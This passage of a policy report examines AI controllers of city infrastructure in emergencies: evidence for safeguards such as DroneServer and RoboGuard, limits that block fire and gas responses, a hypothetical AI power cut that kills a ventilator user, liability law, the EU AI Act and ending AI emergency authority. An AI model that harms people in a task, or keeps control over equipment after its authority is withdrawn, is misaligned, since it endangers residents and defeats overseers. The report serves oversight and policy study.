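| Gas shutoff valves and load-shedding relays | Real emergencies, without AI | Can't handle dangers outside their rules |
| Safety filters | Experiments and other uses with cars and robots | Little evidence with damaged sensors in a disaster |
| DroneServer's limits | 27 scored flights with real drones in netted cages, plus simulations | Few refusals on real drones and no flights in the open |
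| RoboGuard | 35 harmful requests to a real robot, plus simulations | Weaker results in later tests |
| Reachability analysis | 65 seconds of checks with two robots indoors | No crowded or outdoor scenes |
| TwinGridShield | Simulation with an artificial attacker | No real grid or language model |
| Checks using machine state | Written test cases | No equipment carried out the commands |

Staggered commands, signed commands and stop commands are sensible precautions, but there seems to be little published evidence on how well they work with AI controllers, and their failure rates are unknown.

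The safeguards can also contain errors. Ramos Silva and Burke found several in DroneServer, including an altitude check that could have hidden a breach of the fence. They fixed these errors, but the developers wrote and ran all of DroneServer's tests, so a city would need independent testers.

### When a limit blocks an emergency action

Suppose a fire breaks out near the water tank and the crew needs 500 cubic metres an hour. The filter cuts the flow to 250 and keeps lowering it to protect the firefighting reserve, even though the reserve is meant for fires like this one. If an officer can set the reserve to zero, h rises from 500 to 2,000 and the permitted release rises to 1,000 an hour, twice what the crew needs.

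RoboGuard's rule about avoiding hazardous areas could likewise keep a rescue robot out of a collapsed building. A limit on gas shutoffs can also delay an emergency response. If an AI may shut off gas to only three districts an hour and an earthquake breaks pipes in 12, the last three wait three hours, and the delays across all the districts add up to 18 hours of leaking gas. On an ordinary day, though, the same limit would stop a faulty AI from cutting off the whole city at once.

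One remedy is to exempt protective actions from some limits. DroneServer never limits how often a model can order an emergency landing or a return to the launch point. When its data are out of date, it refuses commands that start a movement but still accepts those that bring the drone back safely. This is harder in a city, where a power cut that protects the grid can also endanger a patient.

The city could also set wider limits for emergencies in advance, because if every exception needs a person's approval, the requests may get stuck in a queue like the one that delayed the robotaxis. For example, the city could let the AI close more than three gas districts an hour, but only where seismometers the AI doesn't control have measured strong shaking. An attacker would then have a reason to falsify those readings, so the wider limits should apply only to gas closures and expire unless someone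 renews them.

A physical key could let a fire officer release the tank's reserve even with the network down. The officer would need to know about the key before the fire, and the tank would have to be somewhere a crew could still reach after an earthquake.

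## Who is responsible, and what the law requires

When a fire officer turns a key to release a tank's reserve, investigators know who made the decision. An AI controller's command is harder to trace to one person, because different organisations supply the software, the device, the data and the permission to act. If the command hurts someone, a court has to work out what each organisation controlled and knew. Before such a case arises, lawmakers have to decide who may give an AI emergency powers and for how long.

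### One harmful command

Suppose that 40 minutes after the earthquake, the imagined city's AI controller proposes cutting power to one feeder for two hours. A supervisor approves the command after 12 seconds. A man on that feeder depends on a ventilator with a one-hour battery. His family calls for help, but the network has failed, the repair crew can't switch the power back on by hand, and he dies.

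| Party | What it controlled | What it knew | What it didn't know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI developer | The model, its tests and its instructions | The AI treats a customer with no medical record as having no medical need | This city's records had gaps |
| Maker of the remote switch | The switch and its manual | Crews can't close the switch by hand | The switch would serve homes with medical equipment |
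| Utility that operates the AI | The customer list, staffing and the decision to use AI | The list was three months old | The man had come home with a ventilator |
| City | The order of priority and the emergency declaration | The man's address, which its health department had on file | The utility's list left him out |
| Supervisor | Approval of this command | The screen showed no critical customers | Everything in the rows above |

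Several of these parties had a fact that might have saved him, but none had all of those facts. The supervisor made the last decision and had the least information. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems responsible. It can happen without AI, as it did in Texas in 2021, when officials wrote the form, gas producers didn't file it and utilities cut the circuits.

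### Whether anyone is to blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that when a learning machine behaves in ways neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, nobody is responsible in the usual sense. People normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person could know what it would do and could control it. An engineer who writes a fixed rule meets both conditions, but the maker or operator of a machine that keeps learning may not. Matthias thought society would have to accept this gap or give up such machines, and he considered giving them up unrealistic.

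The responsibility gap is small in the ventilator case, because the developer knew how the AI treated missing records. Even when a command is unpredictable, someone chose to give an unpredictable system control of equipment and could have limited what it could switch off. Matthias's argument is more convincing when learning systems from different companies react to each other. Each developer could test its own grid controller thoroughly and still not foresee how the controllers would behave together.

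Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, describes the opposite mistake of blaming a person who had little control. Her article *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the nearest human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its maker. Her examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

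In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who investigators found had been looking at her phone, but not Uber. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She bore some of the blame because watching the road was her job, but federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety management. The company had reduced the crew from two people to one and disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving.

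Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) sets two conditions for such control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons for acting and the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

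Neither condition requires a person to approve each command, so a load-shedding relay that follows a well-made ranking could meet both with no operator present. The ventilator command fails the tracking condition even though a supervisor approved it, because the AI could not respond to a medical need that was missing from its data. It may also fail the tracing condition, unless someone at the developer or the utility understood what a missing record could cause.

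The theory doesn't specify how much understanding is enough, or how a court should divide the blame among five parties who each understood a little. It is more useful before a disaster, when a city could refuse to connect an AI to its switches until it has named a person who can explain how the AI chooses whom to cut off.

### Negligence and public immunity

Courts usually start with negligence. The man's family would have to show that a defendant owed him a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused his death. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put reasonable care into a formula, under which it is negligent to skip a precaution if

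B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. This is the same as the cost-loss rule for alarms, except that the loss falls on someone else.

Suppose updating the customer list every week would cost the utility $40,000 a year, and a court values the loss from a death at $10 million. If staff phone homes before each power cut, the chance that an outdated record leads to a death is one in 500 a year. P × L is then $20,000, and skipping the updates is not negligent under the formula. If the AI cuts power without the phone calls and the chance rises to one in 100, P × L becomes $100,000, and skipping them is negligent. The list is no less accurate than before, but automation has raised the standard of care for it. Courts rarely have such numbers, but they often reason similarly.

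Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault, and the plaintiff still has to prove the case.

Claims against public bodies are harder to win. US law protects the federal government from claims over "discretionary functions", meaning decisions that involve policy judgement, and the main federal disaster law repeats this protection. California gives its state and local governments a similar immunity in emergencies. The city's decision to put water pumps ahead of homes would probably be immune. If a regulation had required the health department to share its ventilator register every week, its failure to do so would be easier to challenge.

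The immunity can also cover organizations outside government offices. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court ruled five to four that ERCOT, the grid operator, shares the state's immunity from lawsuits even though it is a non-profit corporation. The ruling protected ERCOT from claims over the 2021 freeze.

The usual argument for immunity is that officials who fear a lawsuit may hesitate to cut power to one district, even when doing so would save the whole grid. This argument is weaker for an AI, because an AI does not fear lawsuits and its designers and buyers made their choices calmly, months before the emergency. Immunity could also give a city a reason to run an AI itself instead of hiring a company that people can sue.

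A compensation fund could pay families without a finding of fault, but it may pay few claims in practice. The United States combined legal immunity with such a fund for injuries from pandemic vaccines and treatments, and the fund has compensated only a small fraction of COVID-19 claims.

### Product liability in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A developer can therefore owe compensation for behaviour it did not predict, which closes part of Matthias's responsibility gap for compensation. In most cases, though, a maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific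 and technical knowledge of the time.

The man's family could argue that the AI was defective because it treated a missing record as proof of no medical need, and that the switch was defective because crews could not close it by hand. The utility and the city made neither the AI nor the switch, so claims against them would normally depend on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier when AI is involved, but withdrew it in 2025.

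Under the new rules, a maker can also be liable for failing to supply security updates for a product it still controls. If a defect and a cyberattack both contributed to the damage, the attacker's part does not reduce what the maker owes the victim. This could affect a manufacturer that ships every valve with the same factory password.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage, such as death, injury and damage to private property. A bakery that loses a day's sales in a blackout can't claim for them. Equipment already on the market stays under the 1985 rules, which don't clearly cover software. Pumps and switches can last for decades, so for a long time a single command may pass through devices under both sets of rules.

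### Why records decide cases

Suppose the utility's log of the fatal command contains only the time and the words "approved by supervisor". Readers will probably blame the supervisor. A better log would also include the age of the customer list, what the screen displayed, how many other requests were waiting and whether the switch responded. An investigator could then see that the supervisor had no way of knowing about the ventilator. Poor records can unintentionally turn a person into Elish's crumple zone.

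In the dispute over San Francisco's stranded robotaxis, Waymo has records that the city can't see. The company voluntarily published the number of its cars in the blackout area, the number of stops, and the share of stops that ended without someone fetching the car. It gave California's utilities regulator more detailed data but claimed confidentiality, so the city doesn't know how long each stop lasted or where it happened. SFMTA points out in its filing that the city can't tell which stops were near fire stations or bus routes.

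The city's records can't fill the gap, because staff create them to deliver services, not to study robotaxis. They show that immobilised Waymos blocked public transport vehicles in seven reported incidents and delayed one by 41 minutes, but transport controllers said there were more incidents than staff had time to write down. The city's records therefore become less complete as an emergency gets busier, while the company's cars keep recording automatically.

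Waymo reasonably argues that experts would have to review the stops by hand to interpret them. A raw count can mislead, as the county's summary showed. But this supports a joint review, which the city has offered, more than it supports secrecy. Regulators could protect passengers' privacy by rounding locations to the nearest block.

San Francisco also fears a long delay, because ride-hailing companies have fought over similar disclosures in California for more than a decade. The city therefore wants the regulator to decide in advance which kinds of data are public. Under the EU's new directive, a court hearing a lawsuit can order a company to disclose evidence and presume that its product was defective if the company refuses. An emergency planner who only wants to prepare for the next blackout cannot compel disclosure this way.

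CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that it can be difficult to produce a robust audit trail of an AI's decisions, even where regulators require one. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically and companies to keep the logs for at least six months. A family that takes a year to find a lawyer may find that the logs have already been deleted. A disaster can also destroy logs, so a city should keep a second copy at a site with a separate power supply.

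### What the EU's AI Act covers

Liability law mostly applies after harm has occurred, while the AI Act tries to prevent harm by imposing duties on the makers and users of systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. They also include, in the wording that SpringLex reproduces, AI that classifies emergency calls or dispatches police, firefighters and medical aid.

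The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples of which systems the rules cover and which they don't, and a companion page does the same for emergency dispatch.

| Field | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights | Analysing traffic flow without changing the lights |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load distribution or shutdown | Warning the control room of a likely outage, as one safeguard among several |
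| Water and gas | Monitoring water pressure | Predicting maintenance for gas pipelines |
| Emergency calls | Judging how urgent a call is | Transcribing a call |
| Wildfires | Triggering or clearly recommending the dispatch of crews | Forecasting how a fire could spread |

The infrastructure examples come from draft guidelines, on which the Commission consulted until 23 June 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). Some of the distinctions are hard to defend. An AI that recommends where to send fire crews is high-risk, but one that warns grid operators of an outage is not, because the operators decide what to do. If they follow its warnings almost automatically, the difference is small. A system that forecasts imbalances on the grid is also not classed as high-risk. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability, but sees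 no direct link to harm.

It is also unclear whether an AI that runs the infrastructure itself counts as a safety component. Recital 55 of the Act, as reproduced by DATUREX, describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are "not necessary" for it to function. If the city replaced its ordinary valve controls with an AI, the AI would be necessary, so a supplier could argue that it was not a safety component. If that argument succeeded, the systems with the most control would be exempt. The 2026 amendments make the argument harder, because their definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. Recitals only guide interpretation, so a court would probably give the definition more weight.

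Robotaxis and drones mostly fall outside the AI Act's direct requirements because vehicles and aircraft have their own EU safety laws. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to move machinery to a similar arrangement. The Commission has to add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties, most of which would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026.

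| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
| --- | --- |
| Infrastructure safety components and emergency dispatch | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were in use before these dates | 2 August 2030 |
| Other systems that were in use before these dates | Only after a significant change in design |

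The last row could matter for decades, because a supplier that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. A private utility could therefore install a valve controller in 2029 that never has to comply. The supplier would also have a reason not to redesign it, even to make it safer.

The delay came about because standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the official technical standards that companies can follow to show they comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date, reports that the bodies had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only give the EU more time. She objects that the Act demands too much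 of high-risk systems. People who live near an AI-controlled gas main might instead object that the delay postpones requirements meant to protect them.

### Oversight and incident reports under the Act

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* summary, developers will have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, with measures that suit each system's risks and autonomy. Mishcon de Reya reproduces the article's wording, which requires that an overseer be able to disregard or reverse the AI's output and stop the system in a safe state. The ventilator command could have formally met this requirement because the supervisor had a button to reject it, but the supervisor lacked time and information.

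The Act requires two people to confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems, but it doesn't require two people to approve shutting off gas to a district. After its false missile alert, Hawaii decided that one person should not be able to send an alert alone.

Instructions for overseers can also shift blame from the developer to the overseer. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if the technology causes harm, it will matter how closely a person followed the developer's instructions. A developer could write "check each customer's medical status before approving" while knowing supervisors have 12 seconds per command. A court should ask whether anyone could have followed the instruction during a disaster.

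The Act also gives people affected by an infrastructure system fewer rights than those affected by a dispatch system. It grants a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI, but excludes critical infrastructure. Someone whose ambulance came late because of an AI's ranking may be able to demand an explanation, but the ventilator patient's family could not use this right to ask why the AI cut off his street.

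After a serious incident, the developer of a high-risk AI system has to notify the authorities. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) gives the deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days if someone may have died, and 15 days in most other cases. The first report can be incomplete. Under the Commission's draft guidance, an indirect link between the AI and the harm is enough to require a report, so the developer would still have to report if a supervisor had approved the AI's action.

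The draft defines a serious and irreversible infrastructure disruption narrowly. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that a disruption is "serious" if it creates an imminent threat to life or physical safety, and "irreversible" if, for example, it requires rebuilding physical infrastructure. A 12-hour blackout that endangered thousands of people but left the equipment intact might not qualify for the two-day deadline. The draft would also leave most incidents in critical infrastructure to existing cybersecurity reporting rules so that companies don't have to report twice. This makes sense if companies describe what the AI did in those reports, but other cities would learn nothing about the AI from a report that lists only a "substation outage".

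Under the draft, companies must also inform the authorities before altering the AI in ways that could affect the investigation. During an earthquake, an engineer may have to fix a faulty controller within minutes. Saving a copy of the old version before installing the new one would let the engineer make the repair quickly and still preserve evidence for investigators.

### American guidance and state laws

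The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, and Pendleton and colleagues wrote in December 2026 that few guardrails had emerged for AI's most acute risks. The most specific advice is in the December 2025 guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven other agencies in the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, because it may be too unreliable and can produce plausible but false information.

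The guidance is not binding, but a court could use it to judge whether a utility took reasonable care. A utility that let a language model shut off gas would have to explain why it had ignored the advice of nine agencies. Arguing that models have improved a great deal since 2025 would be a weak defence without failure rates from realistic disaster tests, and hardly anyone has published such rates. The guidance doesn't rule out the small trained models that already detect faults or hold equipment in a safe state.

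The agencies' less quoted advice might have helped the ventilator patient more. They tell operators to check first whether an established technology would do the job, and to agree on roles and responsibilities with the AI's maker, the equipment supplier and the company that connects the two. They also want staff to practise checking the AI against other sources, including their own senses. If a contract had made one party responsible for keeping the medical list current, all five would have been less likely to assume that someone else was doing it.

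State laws vary widely. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits the government's power to restrict computing, but it also requires anyone who uses an AI to control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as the one from NIST, the federal standards agency. Operators can write the policy after they start using the system, so the AI may cause serious harm before a policy exists.

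California's SB 833, a 2025 bill, proposed a much stricter rule for state agencies that run critical infrastructure. A person would have to monitor the AI in real time and approve each action before it took effect. The bill does not appear to have become law. Its rule would work for a gas shutoff that can wait a minute, but would be too slow for a voltage problem like the one in Spain. If reviewers had many actions to approve, it could also lead to hurried approvals like those that failed to protect the ventilator patient. A better law would set the level of approval for each command.

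### How regulators responded to the robotaxi stoppages

Regulators have moved faster on robotaxis than on any other AI controller because the failures happened in public. China's response was the broadest. After the Wuhan stoppage, the authorities suspended new licences for level 4 vehicles, told local governments to strengthen safety reviews and stopped companies from expanding or starting new tests, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The suspension also applied to Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, whose cars had not stalled. This was hard on them but sensible while nobody outside Baidu knew the cause and other fleets might have had the same weakness.

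Under new rules in Texas, robotaxi operators need licences and emergency response plans, and their fleets face stronger oversight (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, said it had found a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. The agency demanded a solution from the manufacturers (Moon, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, 2026).

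A written plan doesn't prove that a company can carry it out. Waymo had a hotline for first responders in December 2025 but still left dispatchers on hold. San Francisco therefore wants California to require companies to take part in joint tabletop and on-road exercises, consult local emergency agencies on each draft of their plans, and update the plans as their fleets grow. The city says companies cooperate best while they are waiting for a permit, which is a good reason to require the exercises before a fleet expands.

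### Who can start emergency authority

A city that gives an AI wider powers in an emergency has to decide who can declare one. If the AI can declare it, a broken sensor or an attacker can trigger those powers, as the false report of a Nevada earthquake in 2025 would have done. If only the mayor can declare it, the AI may get the powers too late or not at all, because the mayor's phone depends on a network damaged in the emergency.

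Independent seismometers could trigger a few protective actions that must happen within seconds, such as slowing trains. Actions that are less urgent or harder to reverse could wait for a named official's approval, with two or three deputies in case the official can't be reached. A company that runs the AI should not be able to declare the emergency, because it may benefit from having fewer restrictions.

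Since July 2026, emergency officials in California have been able to order robotaxi companies to keep their cars out of an area they specify. A company has two minutes to pass the order to its fleet. The order doesn't give officials control of the cars.

The AI Act also has an emergency exception. If there is an imminent threat to life, a civil protection authority may start using a high-risk system that hasn't passed the usual checks, as long as it requests authorisation during or promptly after the use. If the regulator refuses, the authority must stop using the system and discard its results. Discarding the results is an adequate remedy when the system has produced a list of addresses to search, but not when it has already cut off a hospital's gas.

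One argument for granting permission in advance is that a legislature cannot debate a command while a grid is collapsing. Officials can also think more clearly before a disaster than during one, and they have time to consult people such as ventilator patients. Clear permission would also spare the supervisor from having to choose between breaking a rule and letting people come to harm.

But people who give permission years ahead may not understand what they are agreeing to, like the Colorado customers who found their thermostats locked. A city that lets its AI close gas valves after an earthquake might also be letting it close them during a cold spell, when the danger to most people is the lack of heat. Permission should therefore specify which hazards it covers as well as which commands it allows.

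### How emergency authority ends

Emergency powers are easier to grant than to take back. France declared a state of emergency on the night of the Paris attacks in November 2015, and parliament extended it six times. By the time it ended almost two years later, parliament had written versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law.

Emergency orders for power plants can last in the same way. In May 2025, eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the US Department of Energy used its emergency authority to keep it running. The order lasted 90 days, and the department renewed it in August and November. The department cited a risk of power shortages, but Michigan's attorney general disputed that there was an emergency. People made the decisions in both cases, so the cases are only analogies for AI control.

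Emergency authority could be even harder to end when an AI holds it. Once the city has sent home the crews who used to drive to the valves, it has to find people to replace the AI. The AI may also have performed well during the disaster, which makes keeping it seem reasonable. But the balance of risk changes when the disaster is over. Suppose the AI wrongly cuts off a district once in every 100 days of emergency authority, and the emergency lasts three days. If the authority ends on time, the chance of a wrongful cut is about 3%. If it continues for a year, the city should expect three or four wrongful cuts, nearly all of them after the danger has passed.

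An end date is the simplest limit on emergency powers. In the United Kingdom, emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them, and ministers have to make new ones to keep those powers. Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, which takes a simple majority the first time and 60% after that.

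A city could adapt both ideas to much shorter periods. The duty officer might give the AI authority over gas valves for six hours, the mayor might extend it to three days, and only the council could extend it further, at a public meeting where it has the AI's log to review. Each extension should cover only the commands the city still needs. If the gas leaks are under control but the grid is still short of power, the AI's authority over gas valves should end first.

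When the AI's authority ends, its access to the equipment also has to end. If the council votes to withdraw the authority but nobody cancels the AI's passwords, the AI can still close the valves. Someone outside the company that runs the AI should try to send a command from the AI's account and confirm that the valves do not respond.
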